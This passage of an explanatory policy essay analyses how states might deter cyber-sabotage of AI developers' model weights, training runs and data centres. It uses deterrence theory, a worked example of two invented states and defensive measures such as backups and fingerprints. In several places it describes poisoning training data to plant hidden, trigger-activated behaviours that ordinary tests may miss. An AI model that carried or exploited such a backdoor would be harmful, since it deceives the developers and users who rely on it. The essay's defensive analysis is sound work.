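# Deterrence and retaliation against cyber-sabotage of AI model weights and data centres

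## What sabotage of an AI system is, and what deterrence means

Sabotage of an AI system is deliberate damage to the way it works. The target might be the finished model, the computation that produces it, or the buildings and machines that both depend on. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by giving the would-be attacker a reason not to try. States have sabotaged each other's weapons research for at least twenty years, and most deterrence theory comes from the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The worry now is that AI companies will become targets too, because governments have begun to treat the most capable models (usually called "frontier" models) as a source of national power.

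### What an attacker can damage

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does. They are stored in files, which someone with access could delete, alter or replace. Crude alterations are fairly easy to catch. In *AI Integrity*, a study of secret tampering with models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that developers save snapshots of the weights throughout training and record how well each one performs, so a sudden drop in performance stands out. They worry more about an attacker training a compromised model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. To defend against this, they suggest signing each saved copy and checking where it came from at every stage.

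The training run is the computation, spread over many chips, that produces the weights. An attacker can spoil it through the data or through the software that manages the work. Corrupted data is the worse problem, because it becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by the developer Anthropic in which a small and nearly constant number of malicious documents planted a hidden behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, neither encryption nor limits on access would properly address poisoned training data, and the developer has to filter the data itself. But an outsider who plants bad material on the public internet can't control whether it survives that filtering or has the intended effect. Faults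 in the training software do harm more slowly. Banerjee and Aarne leave them out of their study but think them quite plausible if the United States and China end up in an intense race.

Sabotage can also target the data centre. A frontier site packs tens of thousands of specialised chips into a single building at a known address, and it can't run without large supplies of electricity and cooling. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of these dependencies by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. They estimate that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. The researchers treat chips, power, water, data and skilled staff as resources that a rival can degrade, and note that a country which can't make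 its own chips also depends on suppliers who can cut it off. Their model is qualitative, so it identifies where a country is exposed but doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, claims that one possible attack would cost as little as 20,000 dollars and could put a 2-billion-dollar data centre out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Much of that delay would come from waiting for spare parts, because many critical components come mostly or only from China and some are on back order for years. The firm withheld the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check the 20,000-dollar figure, but the point about spare parts doesn't depend on it.

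### Sabotage, theft and spying

Information security has three standard goals: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems remain as their owner made them), and availability (they run when needed). Theft and spying breach confidentiality, while sabotage breaches integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" more narrowly, for attacks that make a model worse, and use "subversion" for attacks that make it secretly serve the attacker's ends. The wider sense is more useful for questions of retaliation, because both kinds of attack damage something the victim relies on.

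If a rival steals a copy of a company's weights, the company's own model works as well as before, but the company loses its exclusive hold on it. RAND, the American research institute, argues that whoever obtains the weights gains an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them. No response will reliably undo that, since copies can multiply, so a government can only penalise the thief or try to limit what the thief does next. Some copying doesn't involve the weights at all. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using its Claude models' answers in bulk to train their own. If the accusation is right, Anthropic has a serious commercial grievance, but the copying did not damage its models.

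Spying takes information without altering the system. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The White House official who cited the case as a warning did not say that a state was behind it. States spy on each other so often that responding to each instance as an attack would be impractical.

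Pre-positioning, which means gaining access to a system now in order to use it later, is harder to classify. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an invented scenario in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, establish themselves in a company's systems and only then corrupt the next training run. During the first stage, the company has suffered no damage. If it found the intruders then, it would have no easy way to tell whether they intended espionage or sabotage, which call for very different responses.

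Deleting a model's weights is the simplest form of sabotage and often the least serious. The company will notice at once, and if it has kept a copy out of the attacker's reach, it can be running again within hours or days. It would struggle to justify a severe response to such a short disruption.

With subtle corruption, by contrast, the company keeps using the model, perhaps for months, and every decision made or piece of software produced with it in that time is suspect. The nine months that discovery takes in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario is an invented figure, but this kind of sabotage has a real precedent. A program called fast16, which dates from about 2005 but which security researchers described publicly only in 2026, falsified the results of engineering simulations. Analysts at Symantec and Carbon Black concluded that it was almost certainly meant to disrupt nuclear weapons research,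 according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). Fast16 spread across the local network so that every machine gave the same wrong answer, and rerunning a calculation on another of those machines would not reveal the error. The analysts also found that its makers had added support for an older version of the simulation software after a newer one. One explanation is that the victims noticed something odd, blamed the software and went back to the earlier version, and the attackers then adapted fast16 to work with it.

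The table compares the targets by how visible, reversible and costly the damage would be. The entries are rough judgements, since hardly any such attacks are publicly known.

| Target and damage | When the victim notices | Can the victim undo it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, deleted | At once | Yes, if a separate copy survives | Hours or days of lost service |
| Stored weights, crudely altered | At the next performance check | Yes, from an earlier snapshot | Days of work and an investigation |
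| Weights or training data, subtly corrupted | After months, or never | Only by returning to a copy known to be clean | Repeated training, and doubt about everything the model produced |
| Training software, made slow or unreliable | Late, because it looks like ordinary bugs | The fault, yes; the lost time, no | Delay |
| Chips, disabled | At once | By replacement, if chips are available | Expensive hardware and a long wait |
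| Power or cooling, disabled | At once | By repair, if parts are available | An idle data centre, possibly for months |

The visibility of an attack matters most for deterrence. A government can't respond to an attack that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who expects to stay unnoticed has little reason to fear a response. Everyone can see that a data centre has gone offline, although the cause may still look like an accident.

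### What has happened so far

Press coverage up to late 2026 appears to include no confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier developer's model weights or training run. This is weak evidence that no such sabotage has happened, because the quietest attacks are the least likely to be discovered, and a company that found one might well keep it secret.

The clearest public example of a spoiled training project involves an insider. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and then sued him for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars). The company alleges that he tampered with the code of a model training project during June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were shared out (TechNode, 2024). *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) gave a figure of 10 million dollars for the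 damage, but ByteDance says that its official projects and other business were unaffected. Although these are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, they suggest that someone with ordinary access and a grudge may be able to disrupt training for weeks, and that a victim shouldn't assume a foreign state is responsible.

Gladstone AI reports that officials and data centre operators told it of two incidents at American AI data centres. In one, attackers stole intellectual property. In the other, attackers unsuccessfully targeted a component whose failure would have shut the site for months. The second would be attempted sabotage of the kind discussed here, but the account is second-hand and names neither the company nor the attacker. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 are much better documented, but they were physical attacks on a cloud provider's buildings, not on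 a developer's model.

There is more evidence that AI developers are vulnerable than that they have been attacked. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, though Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) consistently said that states were actively targeting American AI. "Targeting" covers theft as well as sabotage, and theft has the more obvious benefit today. Banerjee and Aarne consider state sabotage unlikely at current levels of capability, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China and do not think AI is instrumental in developing weapons yet. They expect both conditions could change soon, so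 they want defences in place early.

Evidence on how to deter these attacks therefore has to come from the sabotage of other kinds of programme, from how states have answered cyberattacks on ordinary companies and public services, and from deterrence theory. The sabotage cases are fast16 and Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. None of this evidence fits perfectly. For example, Stuxnet hit a state's own nuclear plant, whereas the likely victim here is a private company with customers around the world, and it isn't obvious how far a government would go on that company's behalf.

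### Deterrence, on an invented case

There is no real case to work from, so this example is invented. Arvania and Belmark are rival states. Tarn, a private company in Arvania, is four months into a training run when operatives from Belmark, who got into its systems the previous spring, start tampering with the data. Nothing breaks, but the model learns less than it should, and Tarn's engineers spend ten weeks blaming their own code before one of them finds the tampering. Tarn goes back to a snapshot from before the tampering began, losing ten weeks of work and 200 million dollars' worth of computing. Nobody is hurt. Arvania's intelligence service is fairly sure that Belmark did it, but Belmark denies everything.

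**Deterrence** would have had to work before any of this, by leading Belmark to choose not to tamper with the run even though it could. In deterrence by punishment, Arvania might have announced that it would answer tampering with sanctions, and Belmark's leaders might have decided that tampering wasn't worth the sanctions. In deterrence by denial, Tarn might have checked its data so carefully that Belmark expected to cause a day's delay at most and didn't bother.

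**Retaliation** comes after the sabotage. If Arvania responds by disabling a Belmark data centre, it has retaliated, whether or not it ever made a threat. This doesn't recover the ten weeks it lost. The main strategic use of retaliation is to make the next threat more believable, but it can also be plain revenge.

**Compellence** means using threats to make someone act or stop something they are already doing. Suppose Belmark's operatives are still inside Tarn's systems, and Arvania threatens sanctions unless they leave by Friday. Many strategists think compellence is harder than deterrence, because a deterred state can say it never meant to attack, while Belmark would have to back down visibly.

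**Pre-emption** is a first strike to stop an attack that seems about to happen. For example, Arvania might learn on Monday that the tampering will start on Tuesday, and knock out the operatives' servers overnight.

**Prevention** means acting against what a rival may later become able to do, when no attack is imminent. Belmark's motive could easily have been preventive, because it feared what Arvania might do with Tarn's model in two years' time and decided to act while it could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s for a similar reason. Belmark would see the operation as self-protection, though Arvania would see it as an unprovoked attack. Leaders who don't believe they are committing "aggression" may not think a threat to punish it applies to them.

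### Deterring sabotage, and sabotage as a deterrent

So far, Arvania has protected the training run by threatening to retaliate if Belmark sabotages Tarn. But Belmark could also threaten to sabotage the model unless Arvania stops building it. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on this second kind of threat. In MAIM, sabotage is the punishment, and it is meant to deter a rival's bid for dominance through AI.

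People who talk about "deterrence" and AI can mean either one, and the two depend on different conditions. Arvania must be able to find out who tampered with the run and be willing to retaliate, while Belmark must know what Tarn is building and be able to reach it. The two also conflict, because if Tarn's defences were good enough to stop anyone from spoiling a run, Arvania would have little need of its threat and Belmark would be unable to carry out its own.

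## When a threat of punishment deters a cyberattack

Arvania's threat can work only if Belmark's leaders expect to be punished. If they think nobody will notice the tampering, or that Arvania will only complain, the severity of the punishment Arvania has prepared makes no difference. Deterrence theorists usually express this as a comparison between the gain an attacker expects and the loss it expects. Putting numbers on the comparison is useful because the attacker is punished only if several uncertain things all happen, and the chance of that is smaller than it looks.

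### The attacker's calculation

A threat of punishment deters an attack when:

**s × B < d × a × r × C**

The left side is the expected gain, where s is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is the benefit to the attacker if it does. The right side is the expected punishment, where C is the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker. The attacker suffers this harm only if the victim recognises the damage as an attack (d is the chance of this), then works out who did it (a), and then retaliates (r). All of these are the attacker's own estimates, so even excellent investigators in Arvania won't help deter Belmark if Belmark thinks they're incompetent.

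Suppose Belmark is sure it can spoil Tarn's training run, so s = 1, and values the result at B = 10, in whatever units its leaders care about. It estimates d at 0.7, a at 0.6, r at 0.5 and C at 40. The chance of punishment is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so Belmark has a 79% chance of escaping it, even though each of the three chances is at least even. The expected punishment is 0.21 × 40 = 8.4. That is less than 10, so Belmark goes ahead, even though the punishment would be four times as large as the benefit.

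Now suppose Arvania convinces Belmark that it is more willing to retaliate, and r rises to 0.7. The expected punishment becomes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 40 = 11.76, and Belmark does not attack. Belmark is deterred once r exceeds about 0.6, so a fairly small change in this one belief determines whether it attacks.

Threatening a harsher punishment may not make up for Arvania's poor attribution, because a harsher threat is often harder to believe. Raising C can therefore lower r. If Arvania doubles the punishment to 80 and Belmark responds by putting r at only 0.2, the expected punishment falls to 6.72. Nuclear strategy faced a similar problem. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, recalls in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that by the 1960s massive nuclear retaliation seemed too destructive to be a credible answer to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so the United States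 added a conventional defence that it might really use.

The formula also treats the attacker as one person with one set of estimates, but a government is made up of groups whose estimates differ. Nye points out that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of an acceptable risk, and a threat that alarms the diplomats may not reach or worry the unit that runs the operation.

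### An attacker that is afraid of doing nothing

The formula so far assumes that Belmark loses nothing by leaving Tarn alone, which can't be right if Belmark's motive is preventive. Suppose Belmark expects to lose 10 if Tarn succeeds, and sabotage would prevent that. Doing nothing leaves Belmark 10 worse off, while successful sabotage leaves it 10 better off, a difference of 20. In general, if L is the feared loss, the left side of the formula becomes s × (B + L).

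The expected punishment of 11.76, which was enough before, is now well short of 20. Arvania can't close the gap through resolve alone, because even if Belmark were certain that Arvania would retaliate once it had identified the culprit, the expected punishment would be only 16.8. The table shows how far each estimate would have to move from its original value, on its own, to deter Belmark.

| Belmark's estimate | Starting value | Needed to deter | Needed with a feared loss of 10 |
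|---|---|---|---|
| s, chance of success | 1 | Below 0.84 | Below 0.42 |
| d, chance of recognition | 0.7 | Above 0.83 | Even certainty is too little |
| a, chance of attribution | 0.6 | Above 0.71 | Even certainty is too little |
| r, chance of retaliation | 0.5 | Above 0.60 | Even certainty is too little |
| C, cost of retaliation | 40 | Above 47.6 | Above 95.2 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Probabilities can't exceed 1, but an attacker's fear can make L arbitrarily large. An attacker that thinks its survival is at stake will put L far above any punishment a government could plausibly threaten for sabotaging a company.

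Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is a partial parallel. Japan traded heavily with the United States and had a lot to lose from war, but Nye argues that the American embargo on exports to Japan helped cause the attack. It led the Japanese to fear strangulation if they did not take the risk, he argues.

Arvania could also make L smaller by giving Belmark credible assurance about how it will use the model, or by sharing some of the benefits. Assurance also makes the threat of punishment more effective. If Belmark believes Arvania will attack as soon as the model is ready anyway, the threat does little to deter sabotage, because Belmark expects to be attacked either way.

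### Credible threats

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to found deterrence theory, centred it on the power to hurt. He thought this power was most useful when a state held it in reserve and its opponent could avoid the harm by giving way. Nye quotes his 1960 observation that "a threat has to be credible to be efficacious". In the terms used here, Schelling was mainly interested in r, and in the difference between what an opponent suffers if it attacks and what it suffers if it doesn't. He could take d and a more or less for granted, because a nuclear strike, unlike a cyberattack, could not be mistaken for a software bug, and very few states could have launched one.

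Neither assumption is safe for cyberattacks. Libicki's *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), which RAND published after a study for the US Air Force, gives the classic statement of the problem: attackers can easily hide their identities, the damage is hard to predict or even understand, and attacks quickly become less effective as they are used. Libicki also asks whether the victim can hold the attacker's assets at risk, and do so repeatedly, whether third parties will join in, and what happens if the attacker owns little worth hitting. He accepts that cyberdeterrence has a reasonable starting point, but doubts that the conditions behind it hold for cyberattacks. According to SC Magazine's *Cyberdeterrence may be unwise military strategy*, he wrote that game theory supports the idea and that the Cold War gives it a historical basis.

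His least obvious point is depletion. A cyberattack exploits a flaw in the target's systems, and once the victim has seen the attack, it can usually find the flaw and fix it. Using a cyber weapon today may therefore stop it from working tomorrow, whereas the thousandth nuclear bomb could be as powerful as the first. Depletion makes C hard to establish. If Arvania reveals how it would disable a Belmark data centre, Belmark will fix the weakness, but if Arvania keeps the method secret, Belmark has only Arvania's word that the capability exists.

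Doubts about attribution lower r as well as a. Libicki warned that retaliating against the wrong party weakens the logic of deterrence and makes a new enemy. A government that is 60% sure who attacked it may well decide to do nothing, and an attacker can expect that hesitation.

How far this argument holds depends on the kind of retaliation. Libicki's doubts about depletion apply to answering a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but not to sanctions, which don't stop working because a state has used them once. Nye replies to the pessimists that a state can answer a cyberattack with whatever tools suit it, just as it might answer a land invasion with ships or aircraft. He is also more hopeful about attribution, which he regards as a matter of degree and often good enough for some deterrence. But sanctions don't change d, so Arvania's choice of retaliation makes no difference if Tarn's engineers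 keep blaming their own code.

### Costs that need no retaliation

Nye thinks the fixation on punishment comes from the nuclear case, where the aim was to prevent every attack. He compares cyberattacks with crime, which governments try to reduce by several imperfect methods at once. For cyberattacks, he lists punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Denial works mainly by lowering s. Entanglement and norms add bad consequences for the attacker that the formula above leaves out.

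Entanglement means the attacker depends on the victim, so a successful attack hurts both. In 2009, according to Nye, officers in China's army urged the government to sell some of China's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would be very expensive for China, and the government agreed, so the United States didn't have to threaten anything. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese attack on the American power grid, but hardly to one by North Korea, which has few links to the world economy.

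Norms deter states through reputation. If enough states consider an act unacceptable, a state caught doing it loses standing, even if the victim never retaliates. Nye doubts that states could outlaw types of cyber weapon, since the difference between a weapon and an ordinary program may be a single line of code, and nobody could verify that a state had given up its stockpile. He thinks a taboo on certain targets is more promising. The United States has proposed that, in peacetime, states should not intentionally damage infrastructure that serves the public, and a group of government experts at the United Nations took a similar approach in 2015.

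Nye doesn't write any of this as a formula, but it is easy to add. Let E be the cost to the attacker of its own success, and N the damage to its reputation. Deterrence then holds when:

**s × (B + L) < s × E + d × a × (r × C + N)**

N depends on detection and attribution but not on retaliation, while E depends on none of the three. In the example with a feared loss, where r was 0.7 and Belmark still attacked, an E of 9 would be enough to restore deterrence. If Arvania relied on reputation alone to make up the difference, N would have to be nearly 20, because Belmark expects that it will probably escape blame.

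A training run is unlikely to benefit much from either kind of protection. Belmark's own companies may use Arvania's cloud services, and would suffer if Belmark knocked out a data centre that provides them. But nobody outside Tarn relies on a model that is still being trained, so spoiling the run would have almost no side effects for the attacker. It also wouldn't interrupt any service to the public, so the proposed norm may not cover it. A model that hospitals and banks around the world already use is better protected in both ways.

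### Contest instead of threats

The strategists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett go further than Libicki in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017). They think deterrence is the wrong strategy for cyberspace and that the United States should replace it with what they call cyber persistence.

Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, argues that deterrence suits land better than cyberspace. Deterrence aims to avoid contact with the enemy by threatening force. This makes sense on land, where borders keep armies apart and crossing one is a clear event. Computer networks are all connected, so rivals are always in contact and there is no peaceful separation to preserve. Many more people can do serious harm in cyberspace than in other domains, and the capable ones can hide. The United States adopted a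 strategy of deterrence and restraint in 2011, and Fischerkeller thinks it lost ground to opponents who were not restrained. He wants American forces to operate continuously in cyberspace instead, taking small advantages, denying them to others, and thereby establishing which behaviour is acceptable.

In *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, Fischerkeller (2023) argues that nuclear security depends on the adversary deciding not to attack, while cyber security depends on keeping the initiative through continuous campaigns whose effects stay short of the use of force. Each operation is a fait accompli, carried out before the other side could threaten anything.

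If this is right, the inequality is irrelevant to most activity in cyberspace, even if it is correct, because a state facing thousands of intrusions a day can't deter each one with threats. The theory still leaves a role for deterrence against the worst attacks. In Fischerkeller's *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, defence, initiative and deterrence act together across the full range of competition, with initiative as the central approach.

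Some defenders of deterrence want to make persistent engagement part of it. *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, presents persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence by increasing what adversaries stand to lose, alongside Nye's four methods. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised the US government, also chose to update deterrence rather than drop it. Its March 2020 report called for "layered cyber deterrence", according to *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence? (2022)*. Other critics think continuous contest is dangerous. A white paper from HCSS, a strategic studies institute in The Hague, warns that it is likely to trigger new forms of retaliation and speed up the spread of offensive cyber capabilities.

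If Arvania's cyber forces are constantly inside Belmark's networks, they have a better chance of spotting an operation against Tarn before it does any damage. But their presence also gives Belmark grounds to think that Arvania is preparing to sabotage Belmark's own AI projects, which is a particular worry for AI developers. This suspicion increases the feared loss, the one factor in the calculation that Arvania couldn't overcome by making its threats more convincing.

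### Severe attacks and small ones

These theories disagree less than their wording suggests, because they are mostly about different attacks. The table extends each one to AI developers, which none of them was designed to cover.

| Theory | One severe attack | Frequent minor intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | A threat can work if the attacker believes it and expects peace if it holds back | Few attackers will believe in a heavy punishment for a trivial act |
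| Libicki | Retaliation by cyberattack is an unreliable threat, even when the stakes justify it | Retaliation is rarely worth the risk of error, and defence does more |
| Nye | Deterrence has its best chance, above all against a major state with much to lose | Deterrence is partial, as with crime: defences stop the unskilled and sanctions discourage some states |
| Fischerkeller and Harknett | Threats keep a role against attacks that amount to a use of force | Threats fail, and only continuous activity limits the losses |

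Threats fail to deter small intrusions because governments hardly ever retaliate for a single one. Suppose an intrusion into Tarn's network has a 50% chance of giving Belmark something worth 1. Belmark puts d at 0.5, a at 0.6, r at 0.05 and C at 5, so the expected punishment is 0.075, against an expected gain of 0.5. Fifty such intrusions have an expected gain of 25, more than twice what the severe attack was worth. Fischerkeller and Harknett base their case on this kind of accumulation.

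A government can threaten to punish a whole campaign of attacks instead of a single incident. The United States did roughly this over Chinese theft of trade secrets. Nye describes how it indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014, which led China to boycott a joint committee on cyber issues, and then signalled in the summer of 2015 that it might impose sanctions. That September, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or support such theft for commercial advantage. China had previously refused to distinguish this kind of theft from other spying. Sceptics doubted that the theft would stop, but the threat seems to have led China at least to change its stated policy.

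Most of these theorists expect threats to work better against severe attacks, and Nye says people have probably exaggerated the danger of a surprise attack by a major state. But sabotage of an AI project could be an exception for two reasons.

Subtle corruption of model weights can be both severe and hard to notice. The theories tend to assume that a very damaging attack is also conspicuous, like a blackout. The tampering at Tarn was very damaging, yet it went unnoticed for ten weeks. If Belmark had put d at 0.2 instead of 0.7, it would have faced an expected punishment of only 3.36, even from the more resolute Arvania. Subtle corruption also breaks nothing physical and injures nobody, so it probably falls in what Nye calls the gray zone, below the level at which states would treat it as an armed attack. The odds of punishment would therefore be closer to those for a minor intrusion, even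 though the damage would be that of a rare, severe attack.

The other difference is that with AI, a major rival may have a stronger motive to attack than a lesser state does. The usual view is the reverse, which makes sense for power grids. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told a reporter that he didn't really worry about a competitor like China doing catastrophic damage to infrastructure, but did worry about "renegade" lesser states with nothing to lose. North Korea, however, isn't going to win a race to build the most capable model, so it loses little extra if an American company does. A major rival has the most to lose from retaliation, but it also fears the largest loss if it does nothing.

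### Saying in advance what will happen

Declaratory policy is what a government says in public about how it will respond to an attack. It can raise the attacker's estimate of r, and perhaps of C, by putting the government's reputation behind the threat, but it can't improve attribution.

President Roosevelt's policy on chemical weapons appears to be an example of successful deterrence. At the start of the Second World War, he declared that the United States would not use chemical weapons unless its enemies used them first. Nye treats this as both a promise and a veiled threat, and credits fear of retaliation with keeping Germany from using gas against Britain or the United States. Japan did use gas against China, which could not retaliate in kind. Still, it is hard to prove why Germany held back. Hermann Göring later said that Germany did not start a gas war during the Normandy landings because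 its army relied on horses and nobody had designed a suitable gas mask for them.

A vague declaration leaves the attacker to guess at r. The American position on cyberattacks in general has been quite vague. In 2011 the White House reserved the right to respond with "all necessary means", including diplomatic, economic and military ones. A very precise declaration also has problems. Nye warns that an opponent can study a detailed ladder of responses and keep its attacks just below the threshold for the next one. And if the government announces a red line but does nothing when someone crosses it, its rivals will lower their estimates of r.

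The timing of warnings also matters. In September 2016, President Obama reportedly warned President Putin about Russian interference in the American election, and the White House sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow. Officials called this a success for deterrence, but critics said Russia had already achieved its main goals.

In early 2026, the United States had declared no consequences for attacks on AI in particular, according to the agenda Gekker and colleagues published that year. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats, but the government had made no clear commitments about how it would help a private company under attack or respond to the attacker. Gekker and colleagues think adversaries may reasonably conclude that theft or sabotage carries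 an acceptable risk. They add that a government without a policy may end up retaliating anyway, in which case it faces a confrontation without having deterred the attack.

The lack of a commitment matters because the target is private. Nye compares cyber deterrence with the American promise to defend West Berlin. Europeans doubted that the United States would risk New York to defend Berlin, but the American soldiers stationed in the city helped make the promise credible because they would die in any attack. An AI company has nothing like this by default. The closest equivalent might be for the government to depend on the company's models or data centres, so that an attack on the company would also be an attack on the state.

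Gekker and colleagues propose a two-part strategy. A largely classified internal document would set out in detail how the government should respond to different attacks. A short, deliberately less specific public statement would warn adversaries that attacks have consequences. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. Gekker and colleagues suggest that independent researchers begin by working out which kinds of attack call for which level of response and checking what existing law allows. Only senior officials could do the rest, and no office is currently responsible for the work.

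This proposal, a national deterrence strategy, ranked first for importance among the 68 that experts considered. The researchers interviewed five of the 30 people they had invited and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added their own ideas and rated the importance of projects from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated how much effort each would take. The deterrence strategy scored 46.89 for importance, and sharing threat intelligence with AI companies came second with 46.75.

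That first place deserves little weight, because the researchers converted the marks to a steep scale on which a 5 is worth 100 and a 4 only 10, so a few enthusiasts can raise a project's ranking considerably. Experts could also leave projects unmarked. Judging from the average, nine people probably marked the deterrence strategy and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, it would have come seventh. The experts also disagreed about it more than about the average project, and it missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a measure that also counts the effort required and the work already under way. The result is decent evidence that some well-informed people consider this a serious gap, but the workshop didn't try to find out whether declaring a policy would deter anyone.

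Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge a risk in their own idea. A government that publicly designates certain AI assets as strategic may reveal to adversaries that those assets are valuable and vulnerable, so a declaration that raises r may also raise B. Suppose Arvania's announcement raises Belmark's estimate of r from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the expected punishment 11.76. That is enough to deter Belmark if destroying Tarn's model is worth 10 to it, but not if the same announcement persuades Belmark that destroying the model is worth 12.

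How much the announcement helps an attacker depends on what it reveals. Rival governments already know that the leading AI companies matter, and the US government has said so in policy documents for years, so a general statement that sabotaging a frontier developer will bring sanctions reveals very little. A published list of the sites or components whose loss would do the most harm would be much more useful to an attacker, but the government can keep those details in the classified half of the strategy.

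## Deterrence by making sabotage fail

Arvania could also deter Belmark by making the tampering less likely to work, without strengthening its threat. In the original example, Belmark was sure of success (s = 1), valued it at 10 and expected a punishment of 8.4, so it attacked. If better defences at Tarn cut s to 0.8, the expected benefit falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than 8.4. Belmark then leaves Tarn alone, even though it still thinks the operation would probably succeed.

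This assumes that Arvania would punish a failed attempt as readily as a successful one, but it may not, since a failure leaves little damage to point to. If Arvania retaliated only after successful sabotage, the expected punishment would shrink along with the benefit, to 0.8 × 8.4 = 6.72, and Belmark would go ahead. Failure would then have to hurt Belmark in some other way. An operation takes months of skilled work and may expose tools that Belmark can't use again. If Belmark values those losses at 1.5 whatever the outcome, its total expected loss is 8.22 and it is deterred. But if Tarn never notices the failed attempt, Belmark may keep its tools and try again, and two independent attempts with an 80% chance each would give it a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

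Defence can also reduce B, the value of success. If Tarn could have recovered in one week instead of the ten it lost, and the benefit to Belmark is roughly proportional to the delay, B would fall from 10 to 1. This is especially useful against a rival that acts out of fear, which Arvania couldn't deter through resolve alone. A one-week delay would avert only a tenth of the loss Belmark fears, so its whole motive would shrink from 20 to 2. The benefit might not be proportional in a very close race, where a single week could matter a lot.

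### Copies, checks and restarts

An AI company can cheaply protect against deletion of its model weights by keeping a separate copy, so that deletion causes only a short interruption. RAND noted in 2024 that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which fits on a handful of ordinary disks. The company should keep the copy where attackers can't reach it through the network, and load it periodically to check that it works.

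However, each copy is one more thing to steal. RAND advises gathering all copies on a few closely monitored systems and, at its strictest level of security, having no way to recover a lost encryption key. A company that followed this advice exactly could lose its only usable backup if it lost the key. It probably needs at least two copies, stored in different places with separately held keys. Extra copies on staff computers are a poor substitute. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, where they are easier to steal and nobody maintains them as backups.

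Integrity checks detect when an attacker alters or swaps a stored file. When Tarn saves its weights, it can calculate a fingerprint, a short number based on the whole file, and store it elsewhere. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so Tarn can recalculate it before loading the file and compare it with the stored one. RAND recommends a similar check on the surrounding computers, regularly comparing each one with a trusted baseline called a "gold image".

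A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since Tarn saved it, but not that it was sound at the time. Tarn also can't use a fixed fingerprint to check a run in progress, because training changes the weights at every step. It would have to check the data and the software, and perhaps repeat a sample of the steps on separate machines. Those machines would need separately installed software, since fast16 defeated this kind of cross-check.

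Besides making sabotage less likely, checks make punishment more likely because they raise d, the chance that Tarn recognises the attack. In the original example, raising d from 0.7 to just above 0.83 is enough to deter Belmark, even if its attack is still certain to succeed.

Restarting from a snapshot limits the damage from a spoiled run, but how much depends mainly on how quickly the company notices the tampering. Tarn's lost computing cost about 20 million dollars a week. Saving a snapshot every hour instead of every week would have saved at most a week of computing. Finding the tampering after one week instead of ten would have saved nine weeks, or about 180 million dollars.

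A backup doesn't help if it was made after the corruption, because each snapshot stores everything the model has learned so far, including anything it learned from bad data. Suppose Tarn saves one snapshot a week and keeps only the latest eight. If its engineers find the tampering after ten weeks, all eight snapshots contain it. Tarn then has to start again from the beginning, repeating the first four months as well as the last ten weeks. That costs about 540 million dollars, instead of the 200 million it would cost to repeat only the ten weeks.

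Keeping some snapshots from every stage of the run would avoid this, provided that Tarn can work out when the tampering began, which may be difficult. If the tampering added a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, clean and corrupted snapshots could perform the same in ordinary tests. And if an attacker corrupted the data before training started, the only clean snapshots are those from before the model trained on the bad documents.

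All these measures also depend on the people who run them, because someone who can replace a snapshot may be able to replace its fingerprint too. RAND's third level of security therefore requires several people to approve sensitive actions. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank study of threats to American data centres, cites industry surveys in which insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. It adds that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres.

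### Spare sites, power and cooling

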